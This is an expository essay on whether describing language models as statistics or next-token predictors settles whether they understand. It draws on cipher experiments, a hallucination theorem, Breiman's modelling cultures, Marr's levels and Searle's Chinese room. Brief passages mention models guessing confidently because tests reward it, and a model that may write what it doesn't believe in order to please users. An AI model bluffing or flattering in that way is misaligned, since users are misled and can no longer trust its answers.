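Suppose LOOK-UP's table lists falls of 4.8 metres after one second, 19.5 after two and 44.0 after three. A statistician looks for the number k that makes k × t² fit these measurements as closely as possible. The standard method, least squares, gives a k of about 4.89. In EQUATION the corresponding number is half of 9.8, or 4.9. Fitting k this way is clearly applied statistics, and the result is almost exactly EQUATION.

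So if EQUATION understands anything on a model-based account, a statistical method can produce a system that understands. The example is limited, though, because the statistician decided in advance to use t², and that choice contains much of the physics. Nobody gives a language model the right formula for each subject in its training text. Whether training leads it to anything similar is an empirical question.

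On an ability-based account, a system's method doesn't matter to whether it understands. Knowing that a system is statistical might help you guess where it will fail, for instance on cases very unlike its training data, but only actual failures would count against it.

The statistical label is most damaging under Woodward's test. A system could learn a huge number of patterns like the one between plants and their shadows and predict very well, yet be unable to predict what would happen if somebody changed something. Some people may mean this by "only statistics", and it would be a serious criticism. But the formula for water and fertilizer is also statistical, with an error term, and it passes the test. A critic would need to show that a language model's patterns are more like the shadow pattern than the water formula.

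The two extra requirements, the right causal history and consciousness, don't depend on statistics either. LOOK-UP gets its good causal history from real measurements, which are statistical data. Someone who thinks language models have the wrong history is objecting to learning from text. A lack of consciousness, like Chiang's point about preferences, would count just as much against a chatbot made of hand-written rules.

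## What does the statistical description explain well?

We may be able to use the statistical description to predict where language models will go wrong, even if it doesn't settle whether they understand. In 2023, a group of researchers based mostly at Princeton used the description to predict some odd mistakes and then looked for them.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrowed their approach from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later, so it should have a good spatial memory. The bird does better on memory tests than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. Language models developed under pressure to predict the next word of internet text, and McCoy and colleagues expected this to leave traces even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They predicted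 that a model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and better on common tasks than on rare ones that are just as simple.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including sorting, counting, multiplying, forming acronyms, translating into Pig Latin and giving the birthdays of public figures. Most of these tasks have a simple rule that always works.

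### The cipher experiment

One of the tasks was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" To decode a message, you move each letter back, and the method is the same whether or not the message makes sense.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the result to get sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the sentences were written in a cipher, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary ones but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When the words were in reverse order, it restored 97% of the ordinary sentences and 53% of the shuffled ones.

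Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, explains why this might happen:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as English text. If a model could decode the cipher without error, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second wouldn't matter.

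Suppose a model has only roughly learned the rot-13 cipher, which encodes "owl" as "bjy" and "own" as "bja". When a sentence ends in "bjy", the model treats those letters as 20 times more likely if the word is "owl" than if it is "own". But after "building a bridge of their", "own" might be 1,000 times more likely than "owl". Combining the two favors "own" by 50 to 1, so the model guesses "own" when the correct answer is "owl".

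GPT-4 made this mistake on a sentence about a bridge of "their owl", and it also turned "otters" into "others". On a set of sentences that each contained one unlikely word, both models wrote the likely word more often than the correct one.

People do this too, which is one reason it is hard to proofread your own writing. If you are unsure what a word is, it's sensible to prefer the likely one. So this alone is not a sign that GPT-4 didn't understand the task.

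 The results on rare tasks are harder to excuse:

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of three letters | 76% | Decode a shift of two letters | 2% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters of words | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |

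GPT-4 also scored 82% on a shift of one letter. Anyone who can shift letters by one place and by three can shift them by two, so GPT-4 evidently hadn't learned the general rule. People often write about the common tasks in the table. Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful check, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other.

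McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. They used simple prompts, and they note that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy a lot.

These predictions don't follow from the word "statistical" alone. To guess that GPT-4 would manage a shift of three and fail at a shift of two, you would also need to know that it learned from internet text, and that people there write about Caesar's cipher, which used a shift of three.

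### Do reasoning models still show the effect?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues ran some of the same tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It did much better, scoring 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. But its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

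The difference in performance between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it came back on harder versions of the tasks. For example, o1-preview was worse at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order when every word in the list began with "i".

One possible explanation is that the model still produces each reasoning step by predicting text, so the same bias can enter there. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding parts that don't use probability, such as a tool that runs Python code. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher perfectly, and many current systems can write and run such code.

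o1-preview came out in September 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2026 models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still presents the effect as a general feature of language models, but its cipher figures are GPT-4's from the original experiment. Training on checked answers should weaken the effect, because it rewards correct answers no matter how improbable the text is. But pretraining still comes first, so there is no strong reason to assume the effect has disappeared.

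### Why language models make up birthdays

Statistics can also help explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

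They prove that some errors of this kind are to be expected after pretraining, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof starts with a simpler job than writing, which is to sort true statements from false ones. Imagine a list in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random falsehoods. A language model gives every statement a probability, so we can use it as a classifier by accepting statements above some cutoff and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues set the cutoff at 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They then show that:

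error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and the misclassification rate is how often the classifier is wrong. V is the number of possible valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the training text.

If the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a high probability and will sometimes write it. The classifier can also reject a true statement because the model gives it a probability below the cutoff. If δ is small, the model writes statements below the cutoff about as often as they occur in the training text. But false statements far outnumber true ones in that group, and each true one has only a tiny probability, so most of what the model writes from it will be false.

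If a model has to name someone's birthday and the training text never mentions it, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the classifier's cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half its list wrong. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. We would expect this, since a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

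Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate how often a model will face a birthday it has never seen. The number of items that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the sample size, is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Then about 20% of further birthday questions, drawn from the same mix of people, should be about someone whose birthday isn't in the text. A model that gives a birthday as often as the training text does will have to guess on those questions, and it will get at least about 20% of all its answers wrong. It could still be very reliable on Einstein's birthday, which appears many times.

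The 20% is approximate. The full theorem subtracts some corrections that get smaller as the amount of data grows:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements that appear once, N is the number of training statements, and E is now the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million training statements, but about 18% with 100 million.

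The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing a million birthdays doesn't help predict the next one. Many mistakes don't involve arbitrary facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Counting letters follows a rule, so a better model can avoid the error.

The theorem's assumption that all the training text is true favors the model, since real text contains mistakes that the model can repeat. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, counted something as a fact only if the source of the training text could contain it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it said something true that Wikipedia had left out.

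Kalai and colleagues point out that their result applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of a body of text, not only to systems that predict one word at a time. "Applied statistics" therefore explains this error better than "autocomplete" does.

### Saying "I don't know"

In *The Coming AI Winter*, a January 2026 guest post on a political blog, Graziani says that AI is "nothing but statistical learning" and that hallucinations will never go away. Kalai and colleagues disagree with the second claim. They say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered the questions it covers and said "I don't know" to all the others.

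This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a program has a large δ. Suppose people in the training text answer 90% of birthday questions and say "I don't know" to the rest. A model that always says "I don't know" does so 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9 and the guaranteed minimum falls below zero. The model predicts the text badly but makes no false statements. A more useful assistant would decline to answer only when it was likely to be wrong.

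Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't train models to say "I don't know" when unsure largely because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining, so guessing is always better. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

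They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and taking off nine points for a wrong answer. At 80% confidence, a guess would then be worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, so the model should decline. At 95% it would be worth half a point, so the model should answer. This seems sensible, but it can help only if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Web search doesn't remove the problem, because guessing can still raise a model's score when the search finds nothing.

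### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians themselves disagree about what good statistics looks like. Leo Breiman, who taught at Berkeley after thirteen years as a consultant, thought his colleagues were too attached to one way of working. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and described two cultures that study it:

- **Data modelling:** the statistician assumes a formula for what happens inside the box, then uses the data to estimate the numbers in it. The formula relating a plant's height to water and fertilizer is of this kind.
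- **Algorithmic modelling:** the statistician treats the inside of the box as unknown and looks for any function that predicts the outputs well. Breiman put neural networks in this group.

Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture. When he told a prominent statistician about decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no questions, the man first asked, "What's the model for the data?" Breiman had used a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from measurements of their fragments. He had 30,000 compounds of known structure and set aside 5,000 as a test. The tree was right about 95% of the time, and he didn't need a theory of how the fragments formed.

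Language models are an extreme case of algorithmic modelling, because nobody begins with a formula for why people write what they write. The "applied statistics" they use is a kind that few statisticians practised in 2001. In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) recalls that the computer scientists who developed these methods "largely ignored traditional statistics".

Breiman wouldn't have thought this made them less rigorous. He complained that researchers drew confident conclusions from formulas without checking whether the formulas fitted the data. In one study of university salaries, a standard formula gave a statistically significant result for gender, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that such conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He preferred to judge a model by its accuracy on data not used to fit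 it.

That standard works well for a chlorine detector, which is used to answer one question about one sort of thing. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because people ask chatbots about almost anything, and a chatbot's score on one set of questions may be a poor guide to how well it will answer yours.

### What a chatbot's answer lacks

In an interview that the Chinese site Huxiu republished in September 2026, the statistician Jun Liu explained statistics with a jar of 100 balls. If you know that 70 are white and 30 are black, calculating the chance that a handful of ten will contain nine white balls is a mathematical problem. If you have drawn nine white balls and one black, and want to know what is in the jar, the problem is statistical. A reasonable guess is that 90 of the 100 balls are white. There could be 99, but that is less likely, because a handful of ten would then include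 the only black ball just one time in ten.

Liu credits much of AI's recent success to statistical ideas, but he says that large models are weak at measuring uncertainty, which he considers central to statistics. In an opinion poll, by contrast, if 52% of 1,000 randomly chosen voters support a candidate, the pollster can report a margin of error of about three percentage points. Readers then know who was polled and roughly how far off the result might be. When a chatbot tells you somebody's birthday, you usually don't know what text the answer is based on, and it comes without a margin of error. Its developers didn't choose the training text as a random sample of true statements.

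A language model calculates how probable a text is, which can differ from how probable it is that the text is true. The same true statement can begin in many ways, which divides the probability among them, and a popular myth may be very likely text. We also want to know whether the model is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain.

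Calibration is easier to check on multiple-choice questions, because the only possible answers are A, B, C and D. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results, which show that GPT-4's probabilities on such questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

We can also ask how much a prediction depends on the exact weights that training happened to produce. Scientists already run similar tests on other computer models. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a test of CovidSim, a simulation that influenced Britain's response to the pandemic. CovidSim had 940 parameters, and three of them explained between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. One was the time between catching the virus and being able to pass it on. Researchers could judge what values were reasonable for such a parameter, but they can't do that for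 a neural network's weights, which are far more numerous and have no such meaning individually.

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, propose a way around this. They start with a trained network and find a few directions, each a particular combination of changes to the weights, in which the loss rises most steeply. They then make many slightly different copies of the network by shifting its weights at random in those directions. If the copies give similar predictions, the error bar is small. The variance of the shifts in each direction is:

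σ² = 1 / (βλ + 1/σ₀²)

λ measures how steeply the loss curves in that direction, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing the data, and β sets how much the data count. The better the data pin down a direction, the smaller the shifts. In the standard Bayesian version, β grows with the amount of data, and Edeling and Coveney found that this made the error bars too narrow. They keep it fixed instead.

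They tried the method on a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete. They wanted 90% of the held-out measurements to fall inside the error bars. Their version reached that with three directions, while the standard version covered only about 60% even with fifty. This is encouraging, but they used the same held-out measurements to decide how many directions to include, so a test on fresh data would be more convincing.

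Edeling and Coveney also tried the method on a small network that writes chemical formulas one token at a time. With three directions, the number of valid formulas fell from 8,692 to 4,435 out of 10,000. This shows that the output is sensitive to the weights, but a chemist can't use it to judge how far to trust a particular formula. Edeling and Coveney leave large language models for future work, and Highfield, who has written a book with Coveney, says nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations. Even if it worked on chatbots, it might miss a falsehood that the training text repeats consistently, because the copies of the network would probably agree on it.

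Calling a language model "applied statistics" correctly implies that it depends on its data and will get some things wrong. But people also associate statistics with known samples and margins of error, so the label may make a chatbot's answers seem more credible, even though a made-up birthday can look exactly like a correct one.

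## Does being trained to predict words mean that a model only predicts words?

A common argument against language models goes like this:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. Therefore, predicting tokens is all it does.
3. Therefore, it doesn't understand what it writes.

Millière and Buckner call this argument the redescription fallacy. They say people who make it ignore post-training, in which developers train the model for purposes other than predicting text, and mistake the goal that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system does.

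The last step is doubtful too. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out that a system might use the meanings of words to predict the next word. They add that "parrot" and "predictor" are different accusations, since a real parrot copies sounds and doesn't predict anything.

Suppose a text contains "3,417 × 28 =". The next number should be 95,676, and unless the training text includes this calculation, the only reliable way to predict the answer is to multiply. A model that did so would be both predicting and multiplying. Another model might just write a plausible five-digit number, and GPT-4 may have done something like this when it scored 0% at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Both models would be next-token predictors, so you can't tell whether a model multiplies just from knowing that it predicts the next token.

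The word "next" also makes it sound as if a model can't learn anything about longer stretches of text. But the probability of a whole text is just the next-token probabilities multiplied together:

P(whole text) = P(1st token) × P(2nd | 1st) × P(3rd | 1st and 2nd) × …

So a model with perfect next-token probabilities would also have perfect probabilities for entire essays. Real models make errors, which could build up over a long passage. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) addresses this for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. If a checker program could tell the network's passages from real ones, the network's builder could use it to improve the next-token predictions. Once training pushes the loss low enough, therefore, no checker of limited size can tell the passages apart. This result assumes ideal training and concerns only the output.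 Block's machine, with its stored conversations, might also fool the checker.

### What post-training changes

Grzankowski and colleagues hold that redesigning a thing for a new use gives it a new function, but merely using it that way doesn't. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer added colours and moulds, so it is now a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still "just a water displacer", because they see little evidence that the company changed the formula to make it lubricate better. Developers have redesigned language models to answer questions and give advice, so these are now among the models' functions.

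The first part of post-training, on example answers, uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the model is still learning to predict text, just different text. Training on checked answers differs because the model doesn't have to match a human author's next word. The network still gives every token a probability, but this no longer estimates how a person would continue. It is closer to a record of which choices have led to correct answers, so the word "prediction" is partly left over from pretraining.

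The name fits even less well when a model uses tools. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that next-token prediction can then act as a policy, a rule for choosing what to do next. GeneGPT, for example, connected OpenAI's Codex model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Much of the higher score came from the databases, so anticipating what GeneGPT will do requires knowing which databases it can search, and its training objective doesn't include that information.

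None of this shows that post-training produces understanding, because training a model on people's ratings could make it better only at sounding right.

### Does the comparison with natural selection work?

The argument also confuses what a process selects for with what its product can do. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced eyes that really see. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about thought. Evolution shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem is thinking about the problem, not about having children.

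Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give a similar reply to the stochastic parrot objection. Some internal grasp of physics would help a network predict the words in a physics textbook, so training on prediction could favour networks that acquire one. They also say that research on what happens inside models supports this.

Evolution relies on random mutations, whereas training changes each weight in a direction that should lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, and they seem to be right, since both processes keep what works. Alexander admits that evolution corresponds better to the AI companies, which choose how a model will learn, than to next-token prediction, which corresponds to learning within a person's lifetime.

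A more serious problem with the comparison to animals is that eyes don't reproduce, whereas a language model does output next-token probabilities every time it runs. "It only predicts tokens" is therefore much closer to the truth than "animals only reproduce". Muscles might be a better comparison. Everything a physics lecturer says or writes on the board is a muscle movement, but she can still be explaining gravity, so you can infer very little from the form of an output about what produced it.

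Selection also left some cave fish blind, because eyes are of no use in the dark, so you have to examine a fish to find out whether it can see. Similarly, training on prediction will produce understanding only if understanding lowers the loss and the network can learn it before training settles on something simpler. A model's abilities often have a simpler explanation. Millière and Buckner mention that a model's ability to write plausible chess moves isn't very mysterious if its training text contained thousands of games.

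### Marr's levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that we need to describe any system that processes information at three levels:

- **Computational:** what the system computes, and why.
- **Algorithmic:** how it represents the inputs and outputs, and what steps take it from one to the other.
- **Implementation:** what physical parts carry out those steps.

One of his examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds up prices. An old mechanical register does this by turning wheels with ten digits on them, and an electronic one does it with binary numbers in a circuit. The mechanical register "only turns wheels" in the sense that there is nothing else inside, but it also adds. Knowing that it adds lets you predict that three items at £2 will come to £6 on any working register, whatever it is made of.

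We can't attach just any higher-level description to a mechanism. Millière and Buckner describe a fairly strict condition for saying that a mechanism carries out an algorithm. We must be able to match its internal states to the steps of the algorithm, so that changing a state has the effect the algorithm implies. If you turn the tens wheel from 3 to 4 by hand, for example, the total should go up by ten. They say the match is usually only approximate in neural networks.

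"It predicts the next token" describes a network at Marr's computational level, which covers what the network computes but not the algorithm it uses. The programs LOOK-UP and EQUATION both predict how far an object falls, but they use completely different methods. If understanding depends on having the right internal model, then whether a network understands is largely a question about its algorithm, and a description of its task can't answer that question.

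People who say that a language model only predicts words also have to explain why they don't say it only does arithmetic, since it works by multiplying and adding numbers. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that training scores the model on its words, which makes it a word predictor as well. But they can then argue that later training scores the model on its answers, so by the same reasoning it does more than predict words.

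Critics of AI can accept all of this. Bender reports van Rooij and colleagues' view that separating levels of explanation helps cognitive scientists see which level an experiment is about. It would be a mistake to treat a fact about one level as refuting a claim about another.

### "Justa" predictor

In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, made fun of what he called "the religion of Justaism". Its followers believe that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, gigantic autocomplete or stochastic parrot, and that AI taking over from humanity is therefore "justa" science-fiction fantasy. When someone told him that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, he replied that in that case it won't change civilization, "it'll only seem-to-change it".

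This argument is a good response to the claim that a mere predictor must be harmless, because a virus does little except get itself copied and can still kill people. But it doesn't show that models understand, since the steam engine changed civilization without understanding anything. Aaronson would probably agree. He says in the same talk that what AI will do and whether it truly thinks are logically separate questions.

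The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has a more careful defence of "just". In a passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, he calls it "an engineering fact" that a language model does next-token prediction. He then says it is noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen before. He accepts that models can do difficult things, but objects to describing the models with everyday mental words.

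Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, illustrates Shanahan's view with the prompt "The capital city of the Netherlands is". According to Shanahan, we are really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistical patterns in the training text. On this view, the answer is probably "Amsterdam", but we shouldn't say the model knows any geography.

It is reasonable to worry about saying that a chatbot "knows" something. If a colleague knows that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, we expect her to say so tomorrow, to notice if a map disagrees, and to care a little about being right. A chatbot may not meet these expectations. Van Dijk replies that Shanahan's description overlooks the structure that a network builds as it learns to predict, and warns that playing down what models learn could discourage people from studying how they work.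 Shanahan's translation of the question is also more accurate for a base model than for an assistant.

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, the philosopher Lisa Titus (2024) describes a family of models, including Word2Vec and GPT-3, that learn from unlabelled text which words and phrases occur together and use this to produce humanlike behaviour. As Millière and Buckner summarize her argument, sensitivity to statistical properties explains this behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does.

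Titus's claim doesn't depend on the redescription fallacy, because she compares two explanations and says one is better. This kind of claim is more useful because evidence could count against it. It may also be right about GPT-3 but wrong about a later model trained heavily on checked answers.

### Which description predicts more?

Both sides could accept a test: does the higher-level description predict anything that the lower-level one misses?

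Someone with all of a model's weights and enough time could calculate the exact probability of every token, so in that sense the lowest-level description leaves nothing out. The same might be true of a complete physical description of a person. The interesting comparison is between descriptions short enough for people to use.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Suppose you are playing against a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its circuits is hopeless, and predicting it from its program is very hard. But you can assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and ask what a sensible player would do. This works so well against a good chess computer that you would lose badly without it. For Dennett, if a system's behaviour is reliably predictable in this way, there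 is no further question of whether it really has beliefs. Van Dijk applies the same idea to language models, arguing that we credit other people with understanding because it helps us predict them without knowing what is happening in their brains.

Statistical descriptions sometimes predict a model's behavior clearly better than mental ones do. If you were told that GPT-4 understands shift ciphers, you would expect it to score about the same on a shift of two letters as on a shift of three. McCoy and colleagues found a large gap, which the statistical description had correctly predicted.

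Grzankowski and colleagues argue that next-token prediction alone can't explain why one model can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg, while another gives good baking advice. That's true, but anyone defending the statistical description would add that developers trained the first on baseball and the second on baking. A stronger example would be a success we couldn't have guessed from the contents of the training text.

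Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had received offers in a previous round. They take results like this to suggest that language models can use game theory. But the payoffs are the same whichever role the model played before, so game theory doesn't obviously predict the higher offers. The earlier round was part of the text the model was given, and changing that text changes the probabilities of the next words whether or not the model uses game theory.

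Their example of coding agents is much better. These are language models that can edit files and run programs, and they often write a plan, carry it out, test the result and try something else if it fails. If you assume that an agent is trying to make the tests pass and believes the bug is in a certain file, you can make a good guess about which file it will open next. "It will write a likely token" is also true, but it barely helps you predict what the agent will do.

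Goldstein and Levinstein still don't conclude that agents have beliefs and desires. Agents get their goals from the user's instructions and usually start each session with no memory of the last one. They think the most serious problem is that a small change in wording can make an agent behave very differently, which makes it hard to find any stable goal behind what the agent does.

They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate, short-lived agent, so that the one playing chess with you has no interest in the poem you asked for yesterday. The intentional stance would then apply only within a single conversation, where it could still be useful. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. This second reply is riskier, because if we can explain every inconsistency as a lie, no behaviour could count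 against the claim that the model has beliefs. It is worth taking seriously only if we can use the supposed goal to predict when the model will contradict itself.

Even a model that passed this test easily wouldn't convince everyone. You could predict the replies of Block's machine very well by assuming that it understood the conversation, but Block would still deny that it was intelligent.

### Don't brains predict too?

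Sam Altman's 2022 tweet calling himself and everyone else stochastic parrots is a crude version of an argument others have made more carefully. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will pick up next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Alexander concludes on Astral Codex Ten that on the levels where an AI is a predictor, you are one too. If learning by prediction ruled out understanding, people wouldn't understand anything either. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly object that the parrot argument "overgeneralizes", because human thinking also involves a lot of pattern recognition and statistical learning.

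Bender refuses to debate her own humanity, but she thinks Altman was trying to defuse a description of ChatGPT that undermined his company's claims. She sees his tweet as part of a habit of comparing the brain to a computer. Before computers, Descartes described the nervous system in terms of hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano in the nineteenth century, and others compared the brain to a switchboard. Bender concludes that the computer metaphor is "a social fact, rather than a necessary one".

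This history is a good reason to be cautious, but some comparisons with machines turn out to be right, such as comparing the heart to a pump. Scientists can test predictive coding's claims about what neurons do, but they haven't settled whether it is true of the brain as a whole. Bender may well be right about Altman's motives, but a person with a commercial interest can still make a sound argument.

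By definition, a stochastic parrot doesn't mean anything by what it says, so if Altman meant something when he tweeted that he was one, he was wrong. The defensible claim is that people learn partly by prediction and still understand things.

That claim, if true, would refute the rule that nothing trained by prediction can understand. Even if predictive coding turned out to be false, critics would still need a reason to believe the rule. But the comparison doesn't show that language models understand. A small network that forecasts electricity demand also learns by correcting its predictions, and nobody thinks it has a mind like ours.

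Brains and language models also differ in what they predict. A child learns to predict sights, sounds and what will happen when she drops a cup, while a model trained only on text learns to predict what people write about cups. Critics such as Bender think this difference matters far more than the fact that both predict.

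## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

From text, a language model can learn that "coconut" often appears near "palm" and "milk". Critics say that such patterns could never teach it what a coconut is. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Much of the case against this view rests on three thought experiments, about a locked room, a dictionary and an octopus.

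### The man in the locked room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

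Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this claim by imagining himself as the computer. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The symbols were a story and questions about it, but he doesn't know that, and he hasn't understood a word. His argument has these steps:

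1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols by their shapes, according to rules.
2. A person could follow the same rules, and give the same answers, without understanding the symbols.
3. The computer has nothing relevant that this person lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers people to be machines. He believes that brains understand because of their particular physical and chemical powers, and that running a program doesn't give other hardware those powers. He argues that this holds even for a program that simulates every nerve connection in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could carry out that program by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

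Like Chiang's point about preferences, this argument doesn't depend on statistics, or even on learning from text. It applies equally to ELIZA, which Searle mentions by name.

Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle calls the systems reply: the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle also considers the suggestion that a subsystem inside the man understands it. He replies that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

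Searle also writes that he can hardly imagine how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could find the systems reply plausible, and critics complained in The New York Review of Books that he was ridiculing the idea. He argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a person's brain weighs 1.4 kilograms or so and the person weighs much more. Searle needs a reason to think that understanding is different. Asking the man wouldn't help, because he would say in English that he knows no Chinese, but if asked in Chinese he would write whatever the rules produced, which might be that he does.

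Describing the system as a man with bits of paper also makes it sound much smaller than it would be. A language model with 30 billion weights needs roughly 60 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man doing one per second by hand would take about 1,900 years to produce a single token. That doesn't show that the system would understand anything, but it is a reason to be wary of our intuitions about it.

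Searle has a good point about the burden of proof. Good answers can't be the only reason for saying that the system understands, because he disputes that they are enough. On a model-based account of understanding, the missing reason could be that the rules contain a structure that represents restaurants and guides the answers. Searle would reject this too, because the structure would still be formal. But the man's ignorance doesn't show that Searle is right, since the rules could represent restaurants without the man knowing it.

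### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks you to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. You look up one symbol and find several more, and when you look those up you find others. People who decipher ancient languages manage something similar, but they already speak a language and know a lot about the world. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible if Chinese were your first language. In a footnote, he adds that all of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary. His argument is:

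1. A text explains symbols only by means of other symbols.
2. A learner who doesn't know what any symbol stands for can't find out by going from symbol to symbol.
3. A purely symbolic system has only symbols to go on.
4. So its symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

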